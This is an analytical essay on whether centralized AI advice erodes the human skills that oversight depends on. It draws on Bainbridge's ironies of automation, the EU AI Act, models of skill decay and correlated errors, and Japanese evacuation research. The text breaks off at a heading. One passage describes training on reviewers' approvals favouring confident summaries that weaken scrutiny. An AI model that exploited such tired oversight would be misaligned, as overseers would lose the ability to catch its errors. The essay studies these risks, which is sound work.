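# Does centralized AI advice weaken the local skills that human oversight needs?

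## What human oversight requires of the people who do it

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and can reject, correct or stop what it does. Hospitals, companies and legislatures rely on it to catch mistakes that remain after testing. It works only if the overseers can tell good output from bad, and people mostly learn this by doing the work themselves. That ability may fade if the AI does the work instead. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern about industrial automation in 1983. The concern is greater when one system advises people in many places, because they may all lose practice together and the same mistake can reach them all.

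Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, had to decide on the spot whether to reject a recommendation. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

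This is one nurse's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated. Hart saw danger in the treatment that the protocol prescribed after the alert, so testing only the alert's accuracy would not have revealed that danger.

### The steps of oversight

Hart first had to notice the catheter. He then had to work out why it mattered by connecting it to the kidneys, and the kidneys to the lungs. Somebody had to know a better treatment, which the physician supplied, and somebody needed the authority and time to carry it out. Hart could refuse an order, but a doctor had to be within earshot to replace it.

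*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. It treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, where a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Monitoring can fail because a cue is unavailable, or because the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervention requires, among other things, permission, skill, willingness to act and an action that is feasible at that moment.

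Noticing a problem, diagnosing it and knowing a better action all take practised skill. A nurse who had never cared for dialysis patients could have looked at the catheter and seen nothing wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call robust domain knowledge a prerequisite for intervening in a dynamic system or taking over from failed automation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the oversight role usually goes to experts in the field or people trained to detect AI failures.

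An organisation can grant authority on paper, but time depends mostly on staffing and the number of alerts. An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California estimated to Scientific American that about half the alerts from a centralized monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients already at high risk. Skill probably saves some time, since a practised person reads a situation faster, but authority cannot make up for a lack of skill. Under the definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who must approve every decision but does so without real judgment is not an overseer.

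### Central advice and local skill

Centralized decision support means that many people in many places use forecasts or recommendations from one source, such as a national weather agency. Hospitals across the United States adopted a sepsis-prediction model from the health-technology company Epic. Later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than its marketing had promised, although Epic says that clinical studies found better outcomes and that it has since released an improved version. Hospitals can also centralize the checking. The Colorado Sun reported that UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, began sending sepsis alerts to a surveillance centre instead of to the bedside. Each intensive care nurse there watches as many as 500 patients and can open a chart or look into a room by remote camera.

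Local competence is people's ability to assess their own situation, judge advice against it and act without being told. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, showed it when her unit received a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Staff heard that it could help detect hemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe pointed out that those signs change late in a stroke, after symptoms the sensor didn't measure, such as slurred speech or difficulty rousing the patient. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

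Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. OnlineMedEd, a medical education publisher, traces the medical use of both terms to a 2025 article by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives an example of what would be deskilling, in which a lawyer reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them and may lose the ability to spot strategic omissions. A new graduate who only ever reviews such drafts may never develop that ability, which would be never-skilling.

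Researchers need different studies for deskilling and never-skilling. Testing the same lawyer before and after two years could reveal deskilling. The graduate has no earlier skill to measure, so a study of never-skilling has to compare people who trained with the tool against people who trained without it. In a proposal summarized by Cottingham (2026), a research team hypothesizes three routes to never-skilling in medicine: students never build clinical reasoning because the AI supplies answers, they never learn when to trust an output and when to verify it, and they stop monitoring their own reasoning.

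Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts without cross-checking, with error rates of around 55 percent when the information needed to catch the fault was available. Because the pilots were trained, these errors need not reflect lost skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) separates this kind of deference from two other problems: experts may lack an up-to-date picture of the case, or their ability may have faded. Any of the three can lead someone to approve bad output, but more practice would mainly help people whose ability has faded.

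### Working without the tool and catching its mistakes

Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the tool. A colonoscopy study measured this by comparing doctors' unassisted detection of precancerous growths before and after their clinics introduced AI. Error detection is noticing that a recommendation is wrong while the tool is present, as when a radiologist sees that the region an AI has marked on a brain scan is not a haemorrhage. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish oversight as handover, where a person takes over from a failed system, from oversight as detecting errors in a running one. Handover draws on unaided performance. A radiologist who reads scans well alone may still accept an incorrect mark from the AI by the hundredth scan of the day.

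The ability to do a task surely overlaps with the ability to check an AI's work on it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that a student who can state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may also struggle to check an AI-generated argument that uses it. The paper does not claim that constructing proofs unaided is the only way to learn to check them. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's help lowered scores on a maths task, particularly among low-ability participants, who struggled to identify misleading answers. For classification tasks, though, the review concludes that results depended both on users' baseline ability and on whether they recognised when the AI was misleading them.

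Gan and Gan propose a way to measure the gap. Give reviewers new cases, some with known errors, once with an automated checker and once without it. Record the hit rate (the share of errors they flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases they flag), and compute

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If the person and the checker contribute independent evidence and the person uses all of it, their squared scores add up:

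$$d'^2_{\text{together}} = d'^2_{\text{person}} + d'^2_{\text{checker}}.$$

The paper's illustrative numbers come from a model, not from real reviewers. A reviewer who finds 50 percent of errors alone, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, has a $d'^2$ of 2.71, and the checker has one of 6.25. These sum to 8.96, so together they should find 91 percent of errors. The checker alone would find about 80 percent. If the pair also finds only 80 percent, the reviewer is adding nothing, despite being able to find half the errors unaided. This could happen because the reviewer defers to the checker, or because both notice the same things.

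Most studies measure only one of the two abilities. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, observes that most evaluations of AI tools for checking claims measure how accurate the tool is, whether people follow good advice, and how well person and tool perform together, but not what the same people can do later without the tool. Studies that take the tool away do not show whether people would have caught its mistakes. Trattner also cautions that a drop in performance on the day the tool is removed measures what the tool was contributing, and is not by itself evidence that the user has lost any ability.

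### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these abilities a legal requirement. In the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies and make sense of its output. They must also be able to keep the risk of automation bias in mind, reject or reverse what the system produces, and halt it altogether. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

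Article 14 covers noticing, diagnosis and the power to intervene, but it does not mention knowing a better action. For a loan application, stopping the system may be enough, because the application can wait for a human decision. Stopping it would still have left Hart's patient with dangerously low blood pressure. The clause on automation bias calls only for awareness, and research that Gan and Gan cite found that training and instructions have not prevented the bias. Enforcement is also a problem, because being able to override is a capability, which a regulator cannot easily verify (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

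Article 4, on AI literacy, covers providers and deployers at every level of risk. It has applied since February 2025, but the duty is now weaker. The original wording, in the European Commission's *Article 4*, called for measures to ensure, as far as organisations could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires only measures that support the development of literacy, and states that no one has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Its recitals give the burden on smaller enterprises as one reason for the change.

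The same regulation postponed Article 14. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, gives the earlier dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A model of a system that is already lawfully on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without the new obligations unless its design changes significantly.

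The World Economic Forum article argues that Articles 4 and 14 largely assume a stable relationship between what people and machines can do, even though each advance in the machine may remove some of the practice that keeps people competent. Gan and Gan make the narrower point that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI performs the routine work. The narrower point seems stronger. A regulator could read "necessary competence" in Article 26 as a continuing duty, which would put an organisation in breach if its overseers lost their skill. But the Act sets no minimum amount of practice, whereas American nuclear rules require a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence.

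### Four links to test

The claim that central advice weakens oversight is really a chain of claims, and each can fail separately.

1. Does central advice reduce practice? It need not. A radiologist who reads the scan before opening the AI's result keeps practising, and the hours a tool saves could go into harder cases. Checking this takes records of what people still do themselves. In 2016 a US government auditor found that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly manually.

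2. Does reduced practice lower skill? Research on skill retention, which Gan and Gan summarize, finds that disuse erodes cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones, and checking is mostly cognitive. A convincing test would measure unaided performance before and after a long period with the tool and include a comparison group that kept practising.

3. Does lower skill reduce error detection? Some errors are obvious to a novice and some defeat experts, so skill should matter most in between. A test needs people of known and differing skill, a working tool and recommendations that are wrong. Gan and Gan found no study that isolates the effect of a change in practice on later independent detection.

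4. Does the loss outweigh the gain from better advice? Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the overseer catches 6, so that 4 get through. A better adviser is wrong in 2, and the overseer, now out of practice, catches neither. Two get through, and patients are better off even though oversight has collapsed. The sum changes if the adviser goes offline, or if one flaw in a central system produces the same mistake in every hospital on the same day.

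If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, that would rule out this route from central advice to weaker oversight. Automation bias could still weaken oversight, since it can cause even a fully skilled reviewer to fail.

### Why disaster research bears on the question

Weather agencies and governments were sending central forecasts and warnings to large populations long before AI oversight was a concern. People who receive these warnings can often see signs of the danger themselves, such as a rising river or a darkening sky, and have to weigh them against the official warning or the lack of one. Researchers have surveyed them afterwards about what they saw and when they acted. Disasters are therefore one of the few settings with a long record of how people used central advice alongside local judgment when lives were at stake.

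An important weakness of the comparison is that residents usually receive a forecast without being appointed to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight requires explicit assignment, training and a place in an organisation. A resident has none of these, and can ignore a forecast but cannot correct it for anyone else. A household that waits too long for an evacuation order may show how reliance affects ordinary people, but not how it affects a trained reviewer whose job is to doubt the output. Professional weather forecasters are closer to that role, because their agencies employ them to change the automated forecast when they judge it wrong.

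## Arguments and models of how good advice can weaken its checkers

The idea that a good system can weaken the people who check it comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants where computers had taken over much of the moment-to-moment control while an operator monitored them. After operator errors contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems altogether. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute with the same title, counts Bainbridge's paper among those that explained why doing so could make things worse.

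### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate everything that can be specified in advance. The operator keeps the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which in practice are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

The routine work also kept operators in practice. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Fine timing fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience.

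Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators, Bainbridge notes, would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm cannot do this.

Watching is no easier than taking over. When almost nothing happens on a screen, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also lacks a good standard to check against. The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator, and it decides too fast, on too many variables, for anyone to follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions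 look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a poor standard for accepting them, and Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". That seems too strong for some kinds of oversight. Hart, the nurse in Nevada, did not need to calculate better than the sepsis model, because he could see a catheter and knew what it meant for the treatment.

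Bainbridge also reports a concern, for which she gives no data, that the monitors of 1983 were former manual operators "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If the concern is right, the catch rate in an early trial of human oversight is weak evidence of how well reviewers who start ten years later will do, because the first reviewers of a new AI system learned the work before the system existed.

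A shorter passage deals with computers that give advice and leave the action to a person, which is closer to centralized decision support. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when no instructions apply. This conflict resembles the double bind described in Japanese disaster research. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get less practice than those at a plant with frequent alarms.

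The paper is five pages of reasoning supported by a few studies. Strauch cites one experiment from the same period, in which Wickens and Kessel found that operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. That supports the point about lacking a current picture, but Wickens and Kessel did not test whether years of monitoring weaken a skill.

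### From control rooms to AI agents

AI agents carry out many-step tasks, such as changing a company's software, with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to these agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to get something done with the agent while also checking each step it proposes. The steps arrive faster than anyone can read them, so people get into the habit of approving them instead of gathering evidence or working through the problem themselves.

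Mitchell and colleagues also add a mechanism that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often use human feedback to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful still. The paper presents this loop as a possibility. It depends on developers treating approval as proof of good work, and they could break it by checking approvals against an independent measure, such as by planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch.

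A user can stay busy with an agent without overseeing it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgment. An organisation that counts clicks or approvals as practice would therefore overestimate how much practice its reviewers are getting.

One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is running. That difference makes the new task harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

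Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) raises a modern version of the worry about later generations. It argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who built their judgment before it existed, and that firms are now hiring fewer of the juniors who would replace them. Junior analysts hand in much the same memo whether they write it with AI or unaided, so the firm cannot see which of them are learning. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes the same point about whole cohorts. It argues that no individual's output reveals that a cohort has stopped learning, and that the savings on wages look the same whether or not the supply of future experts is intact. Both arguments are plausible, but the hiring figures show only that there are fewer juniors, not that those who remain learn less.

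### A model of checking skill

Gan and Gan turn part of Bainbridge's argument into a model of an organisation that decides how much checking skill to maintain. Three sources of evidence help it to find an error: baseline evidence that needs no special skill ($I_0$), human skill ($K$) and an automated checker ($G$). Measured in units of the squared $d'$ score described earlier, they simply add up. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the share of errors caught is

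$$\text{detection} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{I_0 + K + G} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. Some skill fades every period. Practice and training replace it, but they cost money and take effect later. The organisation foresees all of this and bears the full harm of every missed error, so nobody in the model is careless or short-sighted.

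The result depends on how much staff skill improves detection while the checker is working. With the weakest checker in the paper's illustration ($G = 2.25$, $I_0 = 0.25$), the formula gives 47 percent detection without skilled staff and 87 percent with 5.12 units of skill. With the strongest checker ($G = 16$), the same 5.12 units raise detection only from 99.1 to 99.9 percent. Because this gain is so small, the organisation with the strong checker has little reason to maintain skill. It drops routine practice entirely, and its staff's skill falls to 0.48.

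When the checker then goes down, the organisation that had the weak checker still catches 75.0 percent of errors, while the one that had the strong checker catches 21.5 percent. Both start rebuilding immediately, and after ten periods they catch 77.8 and 71.5 percent respectively. Over a long history that includes such interruptions, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent against 15.0 percent. During the interruptions themselves, it misses more, 41.3 percent against 23.0 percent.

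Several things would change the result. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, so a better tool is a reason to keep more skill. This can happen even in the formula when the limit on false alarms is stricter than about 2.3 percent and detection is low. The organisation could also guarantee a minimum level of detection during any outage. In a version of the example where everyone starts with the same skill, a 50 percent minimum adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker. Alternatively, that organisation could accept a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent during the outage, which would raise its initial detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra skill.

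Promising to retrain people after a failure offers less protection than it seems to, because skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. If new training takes four periods to help and 10 percent of skill fades in each, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$ units.

The model covers an outage that everyone knows about, so it mostly models unaided performance. It leaves out the case where a reviewer defers to a checker that is running but wrong.

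### Models of firms, workers and populations

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) ask how much work a firm should leave with its staff when the AI is better at it. The worker has unaided skill $s$. The AI's capability $\alpha$ is the quality of its output when it works, and it fails with probability $\pi$. The firm chooses engagement $h$, from 0 (the AI does everything) to 1. When the AI works, output is $\alpha + \delta h(s-\alpha)$, where $\delta$ is the weight of the worker's involvement, so involving someone less skilled than the AI lowers output today. When the AI fails, output is $s$.

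Engaged workers learn at a rate $\phi$ and disengaged ones lose skill at a rate $\gamma$. The engagement that keeps skill steady is

$$h^c = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi + \gamma}.$$

With the paper's illustrative rates, $\phi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, an AI that fails 45 percent of the time requires 57 percent engagement, and one that fails 5 percent of the time requires 92 percent. Rarer failures give people less practice, so the firm has to deliberately provide more, which is Bainbridge's final irony expressed in algebra.

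The firm has little reason to do so, because it keeps staff engaged only as insurance. It sets a target level of skill for emergencies and spends most on the least skilled workers, who cost the least to bring up to that level. If it expects the AI to become more reliable, it lowers the target. Expecting a more capable AI does not change the target, because workers' skill matters only when the AI is off.

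Workers' freedom to leave can reverse the pattern. If firms cannot compete on pay, they may compete by offering jobs that build skill, which attract skilled workers most. Engagement can then shift from the least skilled to the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level. If workers care little about building skill, mobility instead leads firms to invest less in it, since the skill may leave with the worker. The analysis assumes that a person less skilled than the AI never improves its output when the AI is working. Gan and Gan assume that such a person can, as does anyone who relies on a bedside nurse to catch bad recommendations.

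*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) leaves out failures and models ordinary productivity. A decision-maker chooses the share of work $u$ that goes to AI. Part of the AI's benefit is the same for everyone ($\alpha$, which had a different meaning earlier), and part grows with the user's skill ($\beta$). Skill drifts towards $\bar S(1-u)$, where $\bar S$ is the person's potential, so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up at half their potential.

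Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\bar S = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, with the paper's illustrative values for the other parameters. The best policy gives the AI one eighth of the work. Output jumps by 11 percent at first, then settles 1.6 percent below its starting level as skill fades. A fully informed decision-maker still chooses this policy because the early gains outweigh the later loss. The long-run loss disappears when $\alpha$ is above 1.25. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) similarly finds that when reliance adapts to observed performance, AI help can raise performance at first but eventually leave it below the no-AI level.

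The trap in the title appears when one person decides how much to use AI and another bears the consequences. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26 percent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. The trap disappears if the manager and worker value the future equally and the worker has no private use for the skill. It is also less likely when the AI's benefit depends heavily on the user's judgment, because skill then keeps its value.

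Returning to independent work may be harder than adopting AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people copy peers who are doing well. People who work alone get a benefit equal to their skill, which is at most 1, while those who work with AI get a benefit $b$. Experts switch to AI only if $b$ exceeds 1. Once everyone relies on AI, anyone who stops using it begins with almost no skill, and others follow only if that person relearns quickly enough to be worth copying. In the paper's default case, the population returns to independent work only if $b$ falls below 0.32. Experts would therefore ignore an AI with a benefit of 0.6, but if low prices raised $b$ above 1 for long enough, they could remain dependent after it fell back to 0.6. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return to 0.49, but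 the speed at which skill erodes does not affect it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds two stable states, and adds that when people rarely switch, the population can split into skilled independent workers and dependent ones. Imitation poorly describes how hospitals adopt AI, because management usually decides which tools staff use.

The results of all these models follow from assumed rates of learning and forgetting, and none of the models includes a person deferring to a confident but wrong recommendation.

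### When weaker oversight still gives better results

If an adviser is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and the overseer catches a share $c$ of its errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error is $e(1-c)$. For the adviser in the earlier example, with $e = 10$ percent and $c = 60$ percent, this is 4 percent. If the adviser improves to $e = 4$ percent and the overseer, out of practice, falls to $c = 20$ percent, the share of cases with an uncaught error drops to 3.2 percent, even though the overseer's catch rate is a third of what it was.

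If the adviser's error rate had fallen only to 8 percent, the same drop in the overseer's catch rate would leave 6.4 percent uncaught, up from 4. The overseer would have to catch at least half of the errors to keep the uncaught rate from rising. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. If the adviser stops making harmless mistakes but keeps making dangerous ones, an uncaught rate of 3.2 percent could be worse than one of 4 percent.

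Organisations may find it hard to tell which case they are in. If overseers are the only source of error reports, the organisation records an error rate of $ec$. In the first example, this recorded rate falls from 6 percent to 0.8 percent, or by 87 percent, while the adviser's true error rate falls by only 60 percent. Declining skill makes the adviser look better than it is, which could then be used to justify checking it less.

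### What changes when everyone uses one source

Suppose a hundred sites each have their own adviser, and each adviser errs independently on 5 percent of days. On an average day five sites get bad advice, and more than ten do on only about one day in ninety. If all the sites instead share one central source that errs on 2 percent of days, the average falls to two sites a day, but all hundred get bad advice on the same 2 percent of days and none do on the rest.

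Local skill matters most on those two days. If staff at each site have a 50 percent chance of catching the error, they save fifty sites on average, but if that chance has fallen to 10 percent, they save only ten.

| Source of advice | Local catch rate | Uncaught errors per day, on average | Uncaught errors on the worst day in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, wrong 5% of the time | 50% | 2.5 | about 6 |
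| Central, wrong 2% of the time | 50% | 1.0 | 50 |
| Central, wrong 2% of the time | 10% | 1.8 | 90 |

The central source with weak local checking averages fewer failures (1.8) than independent advisers with good local checking (2.5). This makes it the better arrangement if ninety failures in one day are exactly as bad as one failure on each of ninety days. But simultaneous failures are often worse, because the sites share ambulances, repair crews or spare beds, and a hospital in trouble can normally send patients to the next one, which is harder when both are in trouble. If harm grew with the square of the number of sites that fail together, the central arrangement in the last row would be about nineteen times as harmful as the independent one.

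Kleinberg and Raghavan developed the idea of algorithmic monoculture in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it, institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers someone whom one bank or employer has wrongly rejected. Applying elsewhere offers little protection if the next place uses a model with the same blind spot, so the paper examines the chance that all the models fail together as well as each model's error rate. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) makes the point for courts, where even an algorithm more accurate than its alternatives exposes the whole system to correlated failure once everyone adopts it.

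The term "perfectly correlated" fits some central systems better than others. A regional storm forecast is right or wrong for everyone at once. But hospitals apply a sepsis model to different patients, so its errors are usually scattered and coincide only when they have a common cause, such as a faulty update.

The table also leaves out an advantage of centralization. One person who spots an error in a central source can warn everyone who uses it, whereas with independent advisers someone has to catch each error separately. If a hundred sites each have a 10 percent chance of noticing an error, and notice independently, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 38,000. So even weak local skill could be enough, if the sites can report back quickly and the centre listens to one dissenting site while ninety others see nothing wrong. The calculation fails if staff everywhere lost the same skill,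 because they would then tend to miss the same errors.

### When losing the skill does no harm

Bainbridge's argument matters in practice only if the tool sometimes fails, nobody else can deal with the failure, and no new skill has made up for the lost one. Someone who thinks deskilling is mostly harmless can deny any of these conditions.

Evidence from earlier technologies gives some support to the view that AI advice does not weaken skills. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They add that few people think literacy damaged human thought, although Plato condemned writing for much the same reason that people now worry about AI. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, that linked technology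 use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This last finding seems to be weak evidence, because people in better cognitive health may use more technology, and people can avoid impairment and still lose a professional skill. They suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because it takes over the composing of thoughts rather than storage and calculation, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

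*The tool is reliable enough.* In Caosun and Aral's model, full automation leaves people better off whenever the AI's net output exceeds what the worker could produce at full potential, even though skill falls to zero. Their examples are data entry and templated correspondence, where losing the skill seems to harm no one. For oversight, the tool has to be reliable on the cases that will actually arise, including unfamiliar ones, and someone has to measure that reliability without relying on the errors overseers happen to report.

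*Something else can check it.* Gan and Gan accept that the necessary human reserve can be small or zero if a second checker still works, the decision can wait, or outside experts can arrive in time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought nobody should build the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. These safeguards all depend on the backup failing in different cases from the tool. If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors, both will miss 4 percent when their misses are independent and 20 percent when they miss the same errors. A second AI model may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the idea that models built from the same components are more likely to give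 correlated outputs. How well AI helps people check AI is an empirical question. Human backups also need practice, and it is unclear where they would get it if the central system does the routine work everywhere.

*The freed effort builds better skills.* The hours a tool saves could go into harder thinking, but Bainbridge cites a study of pilots with mixed results. With the autopilot on, pilots reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They reported planning more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. AI could also teach people directly, as a patient tutor that gives hints. Brookings accepts this in principle but replies that the tools people use are built to give answers, which is what its author, a professor, sees students ask for. People may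 end up with better judgment than before if they spend the saved time on harder cases and get feedback on the outcome, but if they spend it approving more of the AI's output, they do more of the work that Bainbridge thought would leave them unprepared.

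## Surveys of residents in Japan who waited for official warnings

In 2004 torrential rain broke river dykes in Niigata Prefecture, Japan, and flooded the city of Sanjo. Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, took part in surveys of the damage. He writes in *Provision of evacuation information and evacuation behavior of residents* that respondents filled the comments space with criticism of the government. Most blamed the authorities for their losses and their late departure, and many said they would have left if someone had told them to. But in every survey he had worked on, most residents stayed at home even after an evacuation order.

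Katada concluded that people who stayed until an order came, with the water already dangerously high, had become excessively dependent on information and had left their safety entirely to the government. Japanese researchers call this habit of waiting for official information before acting on visible danger "information dependence". Katada came to doubt the usual remedy of more detailed and timely information, because he feared it would make residents more dependent and lead even more of them to wait for the order. If he was right, improving a forecast service makes residents less likely to act before an order, and measures of forecast accuracy would not show this effect.

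The essay gives no sample sizes or percentages, and the behaviour it describes only partly fits the thesis. People who depend on orders would be expected to leave when one arrives, but most residents didn't. Katada attributes this to normalcy bias, the tendency to interpret signs of danger as part of an ordinary situation. In his account, residents never really decide to stay. They dread having to leave, so they put off the decision by looking for more information. When the order comes, they find reasons to ignore it, such as an earlier evacuation that proved unnecessary or neighbours who are still at home. These residents may be able to read a rising river but fail to act on their judgment. If so, practice at reading rivers would not help them much.

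### How an order can teach people to wait

Katsuya Yamori, a disaster psychologist at Kyoto University, has proposed how dependence could sustain itself. He draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of a double bind, in which what a message says conflicts with what sending it implies. An evacuation order tells people to protect themselves, but it also implies that officials decide when to do so. Nakano and Yamori (2018), in a Japanese-language paper about a community disaster group in El Salvador, argue that people learn from repeated orders that evacuation comes after an order. A household can then conclude that it may stay until one comes. Officials who see people waiting issue more orders, which reinforces the habit of waiting. But if officials stopped, the people who had learned to wait would get no warning.

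*Collaboration on Local Weather Information between Weather Forecasters and Weather Information Users* (Takenouchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2014) connects this to how Japan organises its weather service. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues severe-weather warnings, and information flows mostly one way, from its local offices through local governments to residents. The agency has since made its warnings specific to individual towns, and in 2013 it added a new top level for emergencies. Takenouchi and colleagues think these improvements strengthened people's sense that they only receive weather information. They cite a 2010 agency survey about bulletins for record-breaking downpours, which are among the most serious the agency issues. In it, 83.3 percent of respondents said that after such a bulletin they would pay attention to the next one.

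That is weak evidence of waiting, because a person can listen for the next bulletin while packing a bag. In the same survey, only 26.7 percent knew that the warnings had become more local, so the improvement can hardly have changed people's habits much. Answers about waiting can also mislead. In *Knowledge, attitude, and practices of tsunami-prone communities, Nias, Indonesia*, 30 percent of interviewees said they would wait for an official order, but 77 percent said they would head for high ground immediately after a long, strong earthquake, so at least a few must have said both.

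In a 2016 lecture, which Ushiyama (2017) published in the record of a forum on evacuation research, Yamori said that some residents had come to believe they must not leave without an order. He compared the authorities to the boy who cried wolf. They keep changing the wording of their warnings, from "please evacuate" to "evacuate", while residents still leave all the watching for danger to them. He told the audience that he had no quantitative data to support this part of the talk.

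Yamori (2019) later questioned, in *Evacuating actively, passively, or a middle-voiced approach*, whether residents can be neatly divided into active and passive. He gives an example from the floods of July 2018 in Minamiawaji, a city west of Osaka. Members of the local volunteer fire corps were watching a dangerous irrigation pond. They sent pictures of it to the city's emergency headquarters and asked for an evacuation order. The city issued one at once, and the volunteers, who were already there, went from house to house. Anyone who counted the households that left after the order would record them as dependent on officials, although their neighbours had judged the danger.

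### The 2011 tsunami

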